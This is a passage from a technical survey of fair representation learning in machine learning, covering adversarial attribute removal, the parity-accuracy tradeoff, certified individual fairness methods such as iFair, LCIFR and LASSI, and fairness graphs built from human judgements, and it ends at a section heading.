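A protected attribute can remain recoverable from a representation even when the adversary used in training fails to predict it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small recurrent networks to classify tweets while an adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that chance was 50% for every attribute. In one experiment, the task was sentiment classification and the attribute was race, with labels inferred from location and wording. The adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the adversary's architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Across their other combinations of task and attribute, the new network scored between 57.3% and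 63.1%.

One likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while the later attacker trains against a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the main task became impossible to train. New attackers also succeeded on the encoder's own training data, which ruled out the explanation that the encoder had merely memorised how to clean that data. Part of the leak came from rare words, which training may have updated too seldom to remove their association with one group. Adversarial training did help, since without it a new network recovered race with 64.5% accuracy. The dialect data were also an extreme case, because the race labels depended partly on the words.

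Cerrato and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect such leaks. If an encoder never gives two different files the same representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about the group as the original files did. Turning test scores of 600 and 610 into 0.600 and 0.610 brings them closer together, but anyone can undo this by multiplying by 1,000. The theorem covers deterministic networks of infinite precision in which every layer, including its weights, is one-to-one. A layer that gives a feature zero weight doesn't qualify, because it gives the same output for people who differ only in that feature. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders that add noise or round their output to a few values.

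This account fits their finding that attackers could still recover the protected attribute from LFR's output. For methods that added noise or rounded values, including the variational fair autoencoder, attackers' success fell towards chance as the fairness weight rose. The adversarial method does neither. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, its representation still revealed the attribute, even though the decisions based on it were mostly fair. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the prediction stage may have been weak. When outcome and group are correlated, a model that predicts the outcome badly will also tend to treat the groups alike. A data owner who checks only the parity of one model's decisions could therefore mistake poor prediction for successful hiding.

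More recent methods still need strong tests. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) measures the link between the representation and the protected attribute by their squared covariance. This is zero whenever the groups' average representations match, as they do for the four applicants. On community crime data, raising the fairness weight from 0 to 1 reduced this measure from 0.35 to 0.23, each with a spread of about 0.12. The largest gap between the groups' cumulative distributions of predictions fell only from 0.67 to 0.54 for a decision tree and from 0.76 to 0.67 for a stronger tree-based model.

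### The price of exact parity

Suppose an encoder did achieve independence. Every decision based on it would satisfy parity, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors that must follow. Let b₀ and b₁ be the groups' base rates and r the acceptance rate they share. A department that accepts a share r of a group in which a share b₀ has the positive outcome must be wrong about at least |b₀ − r| of its members. Therefore

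error₀ + error₁ ≥ |b₀ − r| + |b₁ − r| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

In the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. If a model predicts a high income for the same share of men and women, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7%, the difference between those figures. For example, a model that predicts a high income for 200 out of 1,000 men and 200 out of 1,000 women must miss at least 110 of the 310 high-earning men and wrongly include at least 87 women, giving error rates of at least 11.0% and 8.7%. Whatever that share is, at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more.

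The total does not determine how the errors are divided between men and women. Men make up 67.3% of the dataset, so a model that could otherwise predict perfectly would minimise overall error under parity by making all its errors on women. It would predict a high income for 31% of each group and be wrong about 19.7% of women, for an overall error of 6.4%. Making all the errors on men instead would raise the overall error to 13.3%.

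If the department allows a parity gap, the lower limit falls by the size of the gap. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on Adult with increasing weight on the adversary. The last column below is 19.7% minus the observed gap.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3% | 8.4% |
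| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8% | 16.9% |

A weight of 5 closed most of the gap and added less than one percentage point to overall error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely reduced the gap further but added another 3.5 points. The theorem alone did not imply any increase in error, because the ordinary network's errors already added up to 27.5%, well above the 19.7% that exact parity requires. The difference between men's and women's error rates hardly changed, from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight. Zhao and Gordon proved that hiding the group helps to equalise error rates if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar and the outcomes are not too noisy. They attribute the small change to a failure of these conditions.

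### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Zhao and Gordon's theorem measures error against the outcomes recorded in the data, which may be wrong. *Provably Fair Representations* notes that when historical decisions are biased, parity may be more suitable than a criterion that depends on those decisions. In that case, lower accuracy on the biased labels does not necessarily mean worse predictions.

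Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants in each group could finish a degree, but past examiners wrongly failed 100 of the capable applicants in the protected group. The recorded base rates would be 0.3 and 0.2. A model that identified every capable applicant would accept 300 from each group and satisfy parity. Measured against the records, it would make 100 errors, but these would all be capable applicants whom the examiners had wrongly failed. The measured error rate for the protected group would be 0.1, the minimum under the theorem.

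This reply works only if the recorded gap comes from mislabelling and the additional acceptances go to the people whose labels are wrong. Parity doesn't ensure either condition. If the department accepted the 200 protected applicants with good records and drew the other 100 at random from the remaining 800, only 12 or 13 of those 100 would be capable. It would then make about 175 real errors in the protected group, compared with 100 if it had followed the records.

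The reply is also weaker if the outcome is a correctly recorded fact. The income labels in the Adult dataset may reflect unfair pay, but a model that predicts a high income for someone with a low one is still wrong. That mistake matters if the decision concerns present income, but may not matter if it concerns something income measures poorly, such as ability. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, take the recorded outcome as fair and argue that admissions decisions may properly consider a student's chance of success. Someone who doubts the labels has to reject that premise for the task at hand, ideally with independent evidence about who was mislabelled.

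### Guarantees against every later classifier

A better attacker may exist even when every attacker tested has failed, so several methods try to limit what any attacker could do. *Provably Fair Representations* proves a general form of the link between parity and the best guesser. The best guesser predicts that a person belongs to the protected group whenever the probability of membership given z is at least the group's share of the population. If B is that guesser's balanced accuracy, no decision based on z can have a parity gap larger than 2B − 1. This limit is exact, but computing it requires the true probability of membership for each z. An owner can only estimate that probability from a sample, and a small error can put a person on the wrong side of the threshold.

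*Provably Fair Representations* therefore offers a second limit, based on how much uncertainty about the group remains after seeing the representation z. With two equal groups, perfect hiding leaves one bit of uncertainty. If z removes 0.1 bits, the limit on the parity gap is 37 percentage points, and if it removes 0.01 bits, the limit is about 12. So even a small leak can permit a large difference in admissions. An owner must also estimate the uncertainty from data. The paper warns that a user who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to test the representation with a weak learner to make it appear fair.

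Other guarantees cover only some later models. In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) train the encoder to reduce the earthmover distance between the groups' representations. If that distance is 0.1 and a model's score changes by at most K times the change in z, the groups' average scores differ by at most 0.1K. A hard cut-off has no finite K, so the guarantee does not cover it. Feng and colleagues also estimate the distance with a linear function, which can detect only a difference in averages. For the four applicants, the estimate would be zero, although the true distance between the groups' probabilities is 0.1.

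In 2021, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev published fair normalizing flows, a method that makes it possible to compute the best guesser of group membership. A normalizing flow is an invertible network whose probability densities can be calculated exactly. The method trains one flow for each group, so members of different groups can share a representation even though each flow is one-to-one. If the owner knows how files are distributed within each group, they can calculate the densities of z and the largest possible parity gap. The guarantee depends on how accurately the owner estimates those distributions. Cerrato and colleagues note that the encoder also needs the protected attribute of each new person.

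FARE avoids density estimation by sorting people into a limited number of cells and releasing only each person's cell. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of protected applicants, and 40%, 30% and 30% of the others. The largest gap in acceptance rates that any rule can produce is 10 percentage points, for example by accepting only people in the last cell. With a large enough sample, the owner can put confidence limits on these shares, and therefore on the largest gap any later classifier can produce. These limits hold only if new applicants come from the same population as the sample, and departments cannot distinguish between people in the same cell.

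All of these guarantees also assume that departments see only z. Lechner and colleagues prove that two features can each be harmless alone but fully reveal group membership when combined. For example, one feature could be a coin toss, and the other could repeat the result for one group and reverse it for the other. Each feature looks random in both groups, but comparing them identifies everyone's group. A department could similarly identify people's groups by combining z with its own data.

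### New populations and new tasks

Zemel and colleagues hoped that one representation would make any later classifier fair. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can do so for every population. For any rule that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a population in which the rule accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. The parity gap is then 100 percentage points, whatever it was in the data used to train the encoder.

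A less extreme case shows how this could happen to the application service. Suppose that nationally 40% of each group is in a "strong" cell and 60% in a "weak" one. One department runs a programme that attracts strong protected applicants, so 60% of its protected applicants are in the strong cell, against 40% of the others. If it accepts exactly the applicants in the strong cell, its acceptance rates differ by 20 points. Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the training data have 10,000 and 20,000. This change in the groups' relative sizes would not affect parity by itself, because parity compares each group's acceptance rate, but a change in the kinds of people who apply from each group can.

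The theorem allows any change in population, however unrealistic. If the groups' distributions shift only slightly, the largest possible gap grows by at most the sum of the two shifts, measured in total variation. Because the theorem allows the population to change, it does not contradict *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019), which promises parity for learning tasks not known in advance. Parity does not depend on true outcomes, so it holds for every task if the population stays fixed and z is independent of the group. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is possible under those conditions.

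Equalized odds does depend on true outcomes, and they prove an impossibility result for it even when the population is fixed. Consider two tasks, such as predicting who will finish a doctorate and who will publish a paper, whose outcomes are neither identical nor exact opposites. Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of both. A malicious department could use the perfect predictor of publishing to decide who is likely to finish. Equalized odds would then require finishers in both groups to publish at the same rate, and likewise non-finishers. If the department instead used the predictor of finishing to decide who is likely to publish, publishers in both groups would have to finish at the same rate, and likewise non-publishers. Together these conditions imply that all four combinations of finishing and publishing occur in the same proportions in both groups, so the groups must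 have equal base rates on both tasks. If the base rates differ on either task, no representation can both allow perfect prediction of the two outcomes and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier.

Real representations never allow perfect prediction, and the theorem does not establish how accurate predictions on two tasks can be while errors stay approximately equal. The smaller gaps that Madras and colleagues measured on most of their ten medical tasks are therefore consistent with it, but they do not guarantee smaller gaps on other tasks. Lechner and colleagues point out that methods that target criteria such as equalized odds need labelled data for the task. An application service that wanted this protection would have to learn what each department meant to predict before it built the representation.

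## Preserving distances between people

The methods described so far make groups look alike, but they can do so without giving similar people similar representations. *iFair* starts from pairs of people instead. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum designed it for a data owner who does not know what departments will want to predict. Applicants with nearly the same qualifications should get nearly the same representation, whatever their gender or race, and applicants whose qualifications differ should get different representations.

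### The definition and the loss

Let x_i be the full file of person i, x_i* the same file without its protected attributes, and φ the encoder. Under iFair's definition, the encoder is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

|d(φ(x_i), φ(x_j)) − d(x_i*, x_j*)| ≤ ε,

where d is a distance function and ε is a tolerance. If two applicants are 0.20 apart on test scores and grades and ε is 0.05, their representations must be between 0.15 and 0.25 apart.

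Dwork and colleagues' condition sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) gives this one-sided form as the general definition. iFair's definition also sets a lower limit, so it rules out giving everyone the same representation if any two people differ by more than ε. But the definition covers only representations, so a department's cut-off can still separate similar applicants.

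Training looks for prototypes and feature weights that minimise

L = λ Σ_i ‖x_i − x̃_i‖² + μ Σ_i,j (d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x_i*, x_j*))².

Here x̃_i = φ(x_i) is the representation, and λ and μ set the balance between reconstructing the data and preserving distances. iFair keeps LFR's prototypes, softmax and reconstruction error, but it outputs the rebuilt file x̃_i instead of the prototype probabilities. It drops the parity loss, the prediction loss and the separate feature weights for each group. The data owner must still list the protected attributes but need not say which gender or race is disadvantaged.

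The strong prototype is again at (1, 1) and the weak one at (−1, −1), and two applicants are at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). iFair uses ordinary distance instead of LFR's squared distance, so each applicant has a probability of 0.66 for the strong prototype and a representation of (0.33, 0.33). Their files are 0.71 apart but their representations are identical, which adds 0.71² = 0.5 to the fairness loss each time the sum counts the pair. The two prototypes cannot separate a good tester from a good student, so the owner needs more prototypes.

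Training also sets how much each feature counts in d, so the similarity metric comes partly from the optimisation, whereas Dwork and colleagues had wanted a regulator or a public debate to supply it. Training can even give weight to the protected attributes. The iFair-b variant therefore starts their weights near zero, while iFair-a starts all weights at random.

### iFair against LFR

*iFair* makes three objections to LFR. LFR is built for yes-or-no predictions, so it does not suit an employer who ranks candidates. It needs a single protected group, fixed before training, and cannot adapt if women are at a disadvantage in one job search and men in another. It also optimizes for accuracy, parity and individual fairness together, and a single representation may not be able to reconcile all three.

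A search for "Brand Strategist" on the German job portal Xing in January 2017 illustrates why parity is not enough. Five of the top ten candidates were women, and the list passed a statistical test of parity. Yet a man with scores of 139 for work experience and 25 for education ranked 5th, while a woman with 123 and 56 ranked 30th, where few employers would see her. The example lists only two qualifications, so another might explain some of the gap in rank.

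The iFair paper also reports a test on 57 Xing searches. A weighted sum of work experience, education and profile views defined the deserved ranking, and a linear regression learned to reproduce it from each representation. iFair raised consistency among similar candidates from 0.93 to 1.00, but agreement with the deserved ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), fell from 1.00 to 0.57. The deserved score did not include gender, so this fall reflects lost information about qualifications. The protected group's share of the top ten hardly changed, from 32.5% to 31%. The paper shows that an owner who needs a particular share can adjust the ranking afterwards.

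iFair's inventors also compared it with LFR on 100 artificial people with two ordinary features and one protected attribute. They assigned the protected attribute at random, then according to the first feature, then according to the second, and left everything else unchanged. iFair's representation stayed nearly the same, while LFR's changed markedly. LFR did better only on parity. One would expect these results from the two methods' objectives, and the inventors had tuned both methods for individual fairness.

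On real data the advantage is less clear. The table compares a logistic regression trained on the original data with the same model trained on each representation, tuned to balance consistency and AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Input | Accuracy | AUC | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Original data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
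| | LFR | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| | iFair-b | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Adult census | Original data | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | LFR | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| | iFair-b | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| German Credit | Original data | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| | LFR | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| | iFair-b | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

*iFair* reports its results as relative changes from the original data. Consistency rose by 6% on COMPAS, 3.3% on the census data and 9% on German Credit, while accuracy fell by 10%, 7% and 1.3% respectively. The paper concludes that iFair is significantly fairer to individuals than LFR at equal or better utility. The German Credit results partly support this, though LFR had the higher AUC there. On the census data, iFair's consistency was 0.01 higher than LFR's, but its AUC was 0.11 lower.

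Accuracy also understates the loss in predictive performance. On German Credit, versions tuned for consistency alone reached an accuracy of 0.72 or 0.73, but their AUC was at most 0.53, so they ranked applicants barely better than chance. A model can score high on consistency by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. The effect on group fairness was also mixed. Both group measures improved by more than ten percentage points on COMPAS and German Credit, but on the census data the gap between men's and women's true positive rates grew from 10 points to 22.

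### How an average hides one person

iFair's definition applies to every pair, but its loss adds up errors over all pairs, so a large error for a few people can disappear in the total. Suppose 100 applicants form 4,950 pairs, and two of them, Ana and Ben, have identical files apart from gender. An encoder preserves every distance exactly except that it moves Ana by 0.5. This affects only the 99 pairs that include her, and none by more than 0.5, so the average squared error is at most

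(99 / 4,950) × 0.5² = 0.005.

Another encoder that got every distance wrong by 0.1 would have an average squared error of 0.01. It satisfies the definition with a tolerance of 0.1, while the encoder that moved Ana puts her 0.5 away from her exact equal. Training would still favor the encoder that moved Ana because its average is lower. Moving one person affects 2/n of the pairs among n people, so with 1,000 applicants the same error would add only a tenth as much to the average. The error would not show up clearly in consistency either, because consistency is also an average.

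### Certificates for one person at a time

A guarantee for each person requires an exact rule for who is similar to whom. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) let a regulator write this rule in logic. Two people might count as similar, for example, if they match on every categorical attribute except race and differ by no more than a set amount on each numerical one. Their method, LCIFR, trains the encoder by repeatedly searching for pairs of similar people that it places too far apart, then adjusting it to bring them closer.

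The search can miss cases, so the owner checks the finished encoder f. For each applicant x, the owner computes

ε = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ over all x′ similar to x,

where the norm is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The maximum covers every possible file, including those of people who do not exist. Ruoss and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which a solver can settle exactly for a small network. Everyone similar to x then lies in a box of radius ε around z = f(x). The owner sends z and ε to the department, which tries to prove that its classifier gives the same decision throughout the box. The department needs neither the rule nor the file.

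Suppose an applicant has z = (0.50, 0.60) and ε = 0.04, and a department accepts anyone whose coordinates add up to at least 1. The lowest total in the box is 0.46 + 0.56 = 1.02, so the department would accept everyone similar to this applicant and can issue a certificate. With a cut-off of 1.05, it would still accept the applicant, whose total is 1.10, but could not issue the certificate. The lack of a certificate does not prove unfairness, because the corner at (0.46, 0.56) may not be the representation of any possible person.

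The table gives results for a demanding rule that ignores certain categorical attributes and allows small numerical differences. On Adult, for example, it ignores gender and allows an age gap of about four years. The baseline is the same kind of encoder trained without the fairness loss.

| Dataset | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Accuracy without / with LCIFR | Certified without / with LCIFR |
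|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.4% | 83.3% / 81.3% | 47.5% / 97.6% |
| COMPAS | 55.6% | 65.6% / 63.7% | 30.9% / 75.6% |
| Crime | 50.4% | 84.4% / 81.5% | 6.2% / 63.3% |
| German Credit | 71.0% | 76.0% / 70.0% | 68.0% / 95.5% |
| Health | 68.0% | 80.7% / 80.7% | 24.7% / 97.3% |
| Law School | 73.7% | 84.4% / 84.5% | 11.6% / 28.9% |

The Health result is impressive because certification rose by 72.6 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. On German Credit, the result is unimpressive because the certified model was less accurate than always predicting good credit. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a constant decision could be certified for everyone. They attribute the low figure for Law School to the small weight they gave the fairness loss on that dataset.

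No useful classifier can be certified for every possible person if the similarity rule tolerates numerical differences. If applicants count as similar whenever their scores differ by at most 0.3, a chain of similar people connects the strongest applicant to the weakest. Certifying everyone in the chain would force the department to accept all of them or none, so people near the cut-off cannot be certified. A rule that varies only categorical attributes such as gender creates no such chain between scores, and under such rules LCIFR certified everyone tested on four of the six datasets.

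Departments also have to cooperate by training their classifiers to resist small changes in z. For a small neural network on the Health data, this training raised certification from 34% to 70.8% but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so a department that cared only about accuracy might skip it. LCIFR's representations did carry over to new tasks, with between 86.1% and 98.4% of patients certified on five medical predictions for which the encoder had not been trained.

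### Certificates for images

Rules about attributes do not work for photographs, because two pictures of the same face can differ in every pixel. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, defined similarity with Glow, a normalizing flow that turns an image into a list of numbers and back. They averaged these numbers over images with an attribute, such as pale skin, and over images without it, and took the difference as a direction a. The images similar to one with code z are those with codes

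z + t·a, for |t| ≤ ε.

This is a straight line of codes, along which the skin in the reconstructed picture gradually becomes lighter or darker.

The LASSI method trains an encoder to map all points on the line close together, then uses random noise to obtain a guarantee. The owner adds noise to a position on the line many times and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. A theorem limits how far that centre can move as the position changes along the line, and this limit is called d_cs. The department adds noise to the representation and takes its classifier's most common answer, which cannot change within some radius d_rs. If d_cs is smaller than d_rs, every image on the line gets the same answer. Both steps rely on sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the certificate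 is valid with a probability of at least 99.8%.

Peychev and colleagues trained models to predict whether celebrities in photographs were smiling and tested them on 312 images. When they varied only skin tone, they could certify 0.6% of images with ordinary training, 12.2% with training on extra generated images and 98.0% with LASSI. Accuracy stayed at about 86%. When they varied skin tone, apparent age and blond hair together, they could certify 86.5% of images with LASSI and none with ordinary training.

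The results depend heavily on the choice of direction, however. When Peychev and colleagues took the direction *a* from a linear classifier instead, ordinary training reached 34.0% for skin tone, training with extra images 90.3% and LASSI 98.8%. Each certificate covers only the pictures that Glow generates along one line. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that people might see other images as similar and that certificates may not carry over from the generative model to the real world.

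### From one neighbourhood to everyone

LCIFR and LASSI certify fairness between one person and those similar to them, so a department must repeat the check for each new applicant. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) argues that such local checks cannot establish individual fairness, which concerns any two possible applicants who differ only in protected attributes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the full problem as a search for any pair of similar people whose outcomes differ. It also describes the weaker goal of limiting the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour gets a different outcome.

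Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for the full guarantee. They start with a network that a verification program has proved fair for all possible inputs, which is easy while the network is still inaccurate. They then randomly alter the protected attribute during training so that, on average, updates don't make the network depend on it. In their tests on the Law School data, changing gender never changed a decision, while with LCIFR only 51.1% of decisions were unaffected. Both methods had an accuracy of 84.4%. They also object to judging fairness by percentages, because LCIFR's rate of 99.1% on the Health data still left 393 people whose outcome depended on their gender.

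Zhang and Sun's guarantee is weaker than it sounds because their proof concerns the expected update and approximates the network as linear for small steps. They also do not report running the verification program on the trained networks. Their definition varies only the protected attribute, so a model that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically. Hardt and colleagues rejected this approach, which is called "fairness through unawareness."

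Other recent work checks or repairs existing models. The verification tool *NNV3* (2026) certified 87% to 89% of the people it tested on Adult when only the protected attribute changed, taking under a second for each. The share fell as the tool allowed larger differences in other features, as expected from the chain of similar applicants. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) compute a box around the internal features of everyone similar to a given person and train the network further to shrink it. They then alter the network's last layer until everyone in the box provably gets the same decision. To avoid needless changes, they replace the box with a tighter region that excludes impossible combinations of features.

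The proof covers only the neighbourhoods that the owner submits for repair. Beyond them, Ma and colleagues measured average reductions in unfairness of 95.93% on full datasets and 93.16% over the whole input space. The best earlier repair method achieved 71.44% and 72.67%.

### Proxies and inflated scores

A certificate's value depends on the rule it certifies, and neither iFair's distances nor a rule about recorded attributes distinguishes fair differences from unfair ones. Suppose two applicants have the same grades and test scores but live in different parts of a segregated city, and their files are 1 apart because their postcodes differ. Postcode is not a protected attribute, so iFair's definition requires their representations to stay about 1 apart. A department could then use that difference to favour one race. *iFair* concedes that an owner should ideally take such correlations into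 account, but says this is usually beyond the scope of the specification.

In iFair's evaluation, a logistic regression predicted the protected attribute much less accurately from iFair's representations than from data without that attribute. But a linear test can miss nonlinear relationships, and iFair's definition of fairness, which requires preserving distances, gives no reason to expect this result. In the experiment's artificial data, one feature determined the group, so preserving distances perfectly would also have preserved information about group membership. The drop in accuracy probably came from representing each record as a blend of 10 to 30 prototypes, which loses detail from all features, including proxies for the protected attribute.

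An owner could declare postcode protected, and a regulator using LCIFR could write a rule that excludes it. These measures work for a proxy that someone has identified, but they also discard any legitimate information it carries. They do not help when the proxy is a combination of many items that are harmless individually.

Scores that reflect privilege are harder still, because the owner cannot simply ignore them. Suppose two applicants would each score 1300 on the SAT at a first attempt, but one reports 1380 after tutoring and retakes. iFair preserves the 80-point gap as if it were a difference in merit. A rule that tolerated gaps of 80 points would treat these two applicants as similar, but it would do the same for every other pair within 80 points, including those whose scores differ because one applicant knows more. On the Law School data, Ruoss and colleagues tried to counter this kind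 of disadvantage with a quantile rule, which compares people by rank instead of raw score. LCIFR certified 76.9% of people under this rule, against 56.5% without the fairness loss, and accuracy stayed at 84.2%. The rule assumes that equal ranks mean equal merit, which someone still has to justify.

Formulas are attractive partly because they cover every pair at once. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) note in *FairExpand* that studies of individual fairness often assume such complete information exists. But no formula can determine from the two files which applicant paid for the retakes. Lahoti and colleagues therefore later added judgements from outside the files about which people are equally deserving.

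## Replacing the similarity metric with judgements about pairs

Lahoti and colleagues record these judgements in a fairness graph. Each node is a person, and an edge joins two people whom someone considers equally deserving for the task. During training, their method, Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), moves the representations of linked people closer together. PFR needs no judgements about later applicants, because it computes their representations from their files alone.

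Proponents of asking about pairs argue that people cannot give a reliable numerical distance between two applicants but can say whether the two are equally deserving. They also argue that these answers contain information missing from the data, and that a small sample of pairs is enough, so nobody has to judge every pair. Each premise is open to doubt, and researchers have tested some of them by asking people.

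### Two ways to build the graph

The most direct way to build a fairness graph is to ask yes-or-no questions about a sample of pairs and draw an edge for every yes. Lahoti and colleagues also define two constructions that start from classes or rankings. One of their examples is academic hiring, where successful researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than those in machine learning because the fields have different publication habits. Suppose a recruiter who knows both fields reads six files, sorts the researchers into three classes and ranks them within each field.

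| Researcher | Field | Citations | Recruiter's class | Rank within field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | Machine learning | 9,000 | Strong | 1 |
| Bruno | Machine learning | 4,500 | Promising | 2 |
| Clara | Machine learning | 1,500 | Weak | 3 |
| David | Programming languages | 2,400 | Strong | 1 |
| Elif | Programming languages | 1,200 | Strong | 2 |
| Farah | Programming languages | 400 | Promising | 3 |

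The equivalence-class graph links everyone in the same class, whatever their group:

W_ij = 1 if i and j are in the same class, and 0 otherwise.

This gives four edges: Aisha–David, Aisha–Elif, David–Elif and Bruno–Farah. Clara has none, because nobody else is in her class.

The between-group quantile graph uses only the rankings. A quantile here is a slice of a group's ranking, such as the top tenth, and the graph links people in matching slices of different groups:

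W_ij = 1 if i and j are in different groups but the same quantile, and 0 otherwise.

If each slice is a third, the edges are Aisha–David, Bruno–Elif and Clara–Farah. Lahoti and colleagues propose this graph for groups that people find hard to compare. Even well-meaning judges may absorb a widespread bias against one group, but that bias should matter less when they compare members of the same group.

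Both constructions produce many edges from little work. If the application service sorted 1,000 applicants into ten classes of 100, it would make 1,000 decisions and obtain 49,500 edges. If it ranked the applicants within two groups of 500 and linked each one to everyone in the matching tenth of the other group, it would obtain 25,000. But one misplaced applicant in a class of 100 creates 99 wrong edges.

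The two graphs for the six researchers share only the edge between Aisha and David. The recruiter considers Elif as deserving as Aisha, while the quantile graph links Elif to Bruno.

### Distances, ratings and yes-or-no answers

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, also assumes that people find it hard to give numerical distances. Most people are not used to producing them and may find it harder to stay consistent as they answer more questions. This assumption is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

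Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, measured how large a difference in risk scores people would accept between similar criminal defendants. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each saw 200 pairs from the COMPAS data, with a score for each defendant, and marked each difference as acceptable or not. Shah used these answers to estimate each person's largest acceptable gap on a scale from 0 to 1. By one estimate, the medians were 0.035 for Black respondents and 0.060 for white respondents. The middle half ranged from 0.020 to 0.100 among Black respondents and from 0.035 to 0.178 among white respondents, about a fivefold difference in each panel. Yes-or-no judgements can therefore yield a numerical threshold, but people may disagree about what it should be.

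Ratings are a compromise, since rating 1,000 applicants takes 1,000 answers and requires no comparisons. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, point out that organisations often already have past ratings, while comparisons would have to be collected. Lahoti and Gummadi, two of PFR's three inventors, co-wrote the study. The researchers recruited 29 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the quality checks. Each participant rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each of 200 defendants was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether each should get bail.

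Wang and colleagues used the ratings to learn distance functions. On defendants left out of training, these functions matched the order implied by the ratings significantly better than ordinary distance between files did. People can therefore provide the data for a metric by rating individuals, without comparing pairs. But participants differed in how they would treat defendants they had given the same rating. On average, they would have given bail to 18.9% of the defendants they rated "extremely likely" to reoffend, but one participant would have released 76.5% of them and at least one would have released none. Asking whether two defendants deserve equal treatment avoids this gap between rating and decision.

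When distances are hard to state, ratings are an alternative to pairwise questions. Lahoti and colleagues accept both, because people with the same rating can form an equivalence class.

### How far judges agree

People may find it easy to judge whether two applicants are equally deserving and still disagree. Shah asked ten annotators "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" for 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, shown on cards that left out race. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone always agrees, was 0.549 for the African-American pairs and 0.512 for the Caucasian pairs. With a yes-or-no question, these values imply that two annotators agreed, on average, on at least 77% and 76% of pairs, respectively.

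Agreement was lower in Shah's study of acceptable gaps, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.43. This fits the idea that people agree more easily on who is similar than on how much difference to allow. But the comparison is loose because the two studies used different respondents and Shah's used only pairs already classed as similar.

Agreement looks higher for text. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) took online comments that mentioned a gender, religion or race and generated versions that mentioned another group instead. They showed each of 720 pairs to nine crowdworkers and asked whether a system that detects toxic comments should treat the two alike. Depending on the generation method, 83% to 86% of answers were yes, and a majority said yes for 94% to 98% of pairs. The researchers built these pairs to be alike, so the results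 are weak evidence about agreement on harder comparisons. Dorner and colleagues warn of substantial disagreement and advise against using the labels directly in high-stakes applications.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, found large differences between the people judging pairs. The researchers showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants and asked whether a model should treat the two equally. The students saw each defendant's race but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They gave no reasons and could ignore any feature. For each student, the researchers then trained the most accurate model that the student's answers allowed.

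For some students, a small increase in error greatly reduced unfairness as that student defined it. For others, the best available compromise was little better than mixing the most accurate model with random guesses. The number of pairs a student wanted treated equally explained only part of this variation. Among students who chose about 16 such constraints, the models' error rates still differed by nearly 8 percentage points at one intermediate level of enforcement. When Jung and colleagues combined all 1,432 constraints, about a quarter of them accounted for all of the conflict with accuracy.

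These judges were students, not defendants, victims or court staff, and Jung and colleagues say that their results should not guide changes to COMPAS. Dorner and colleagues expect stakeholders and experts to disagree less than crowdworkers, but they did not test this. Lahoti and colleagues assume that judges largely agree, and concede that PFR loses its advantage if they do not.

### Knowledge from outside the file

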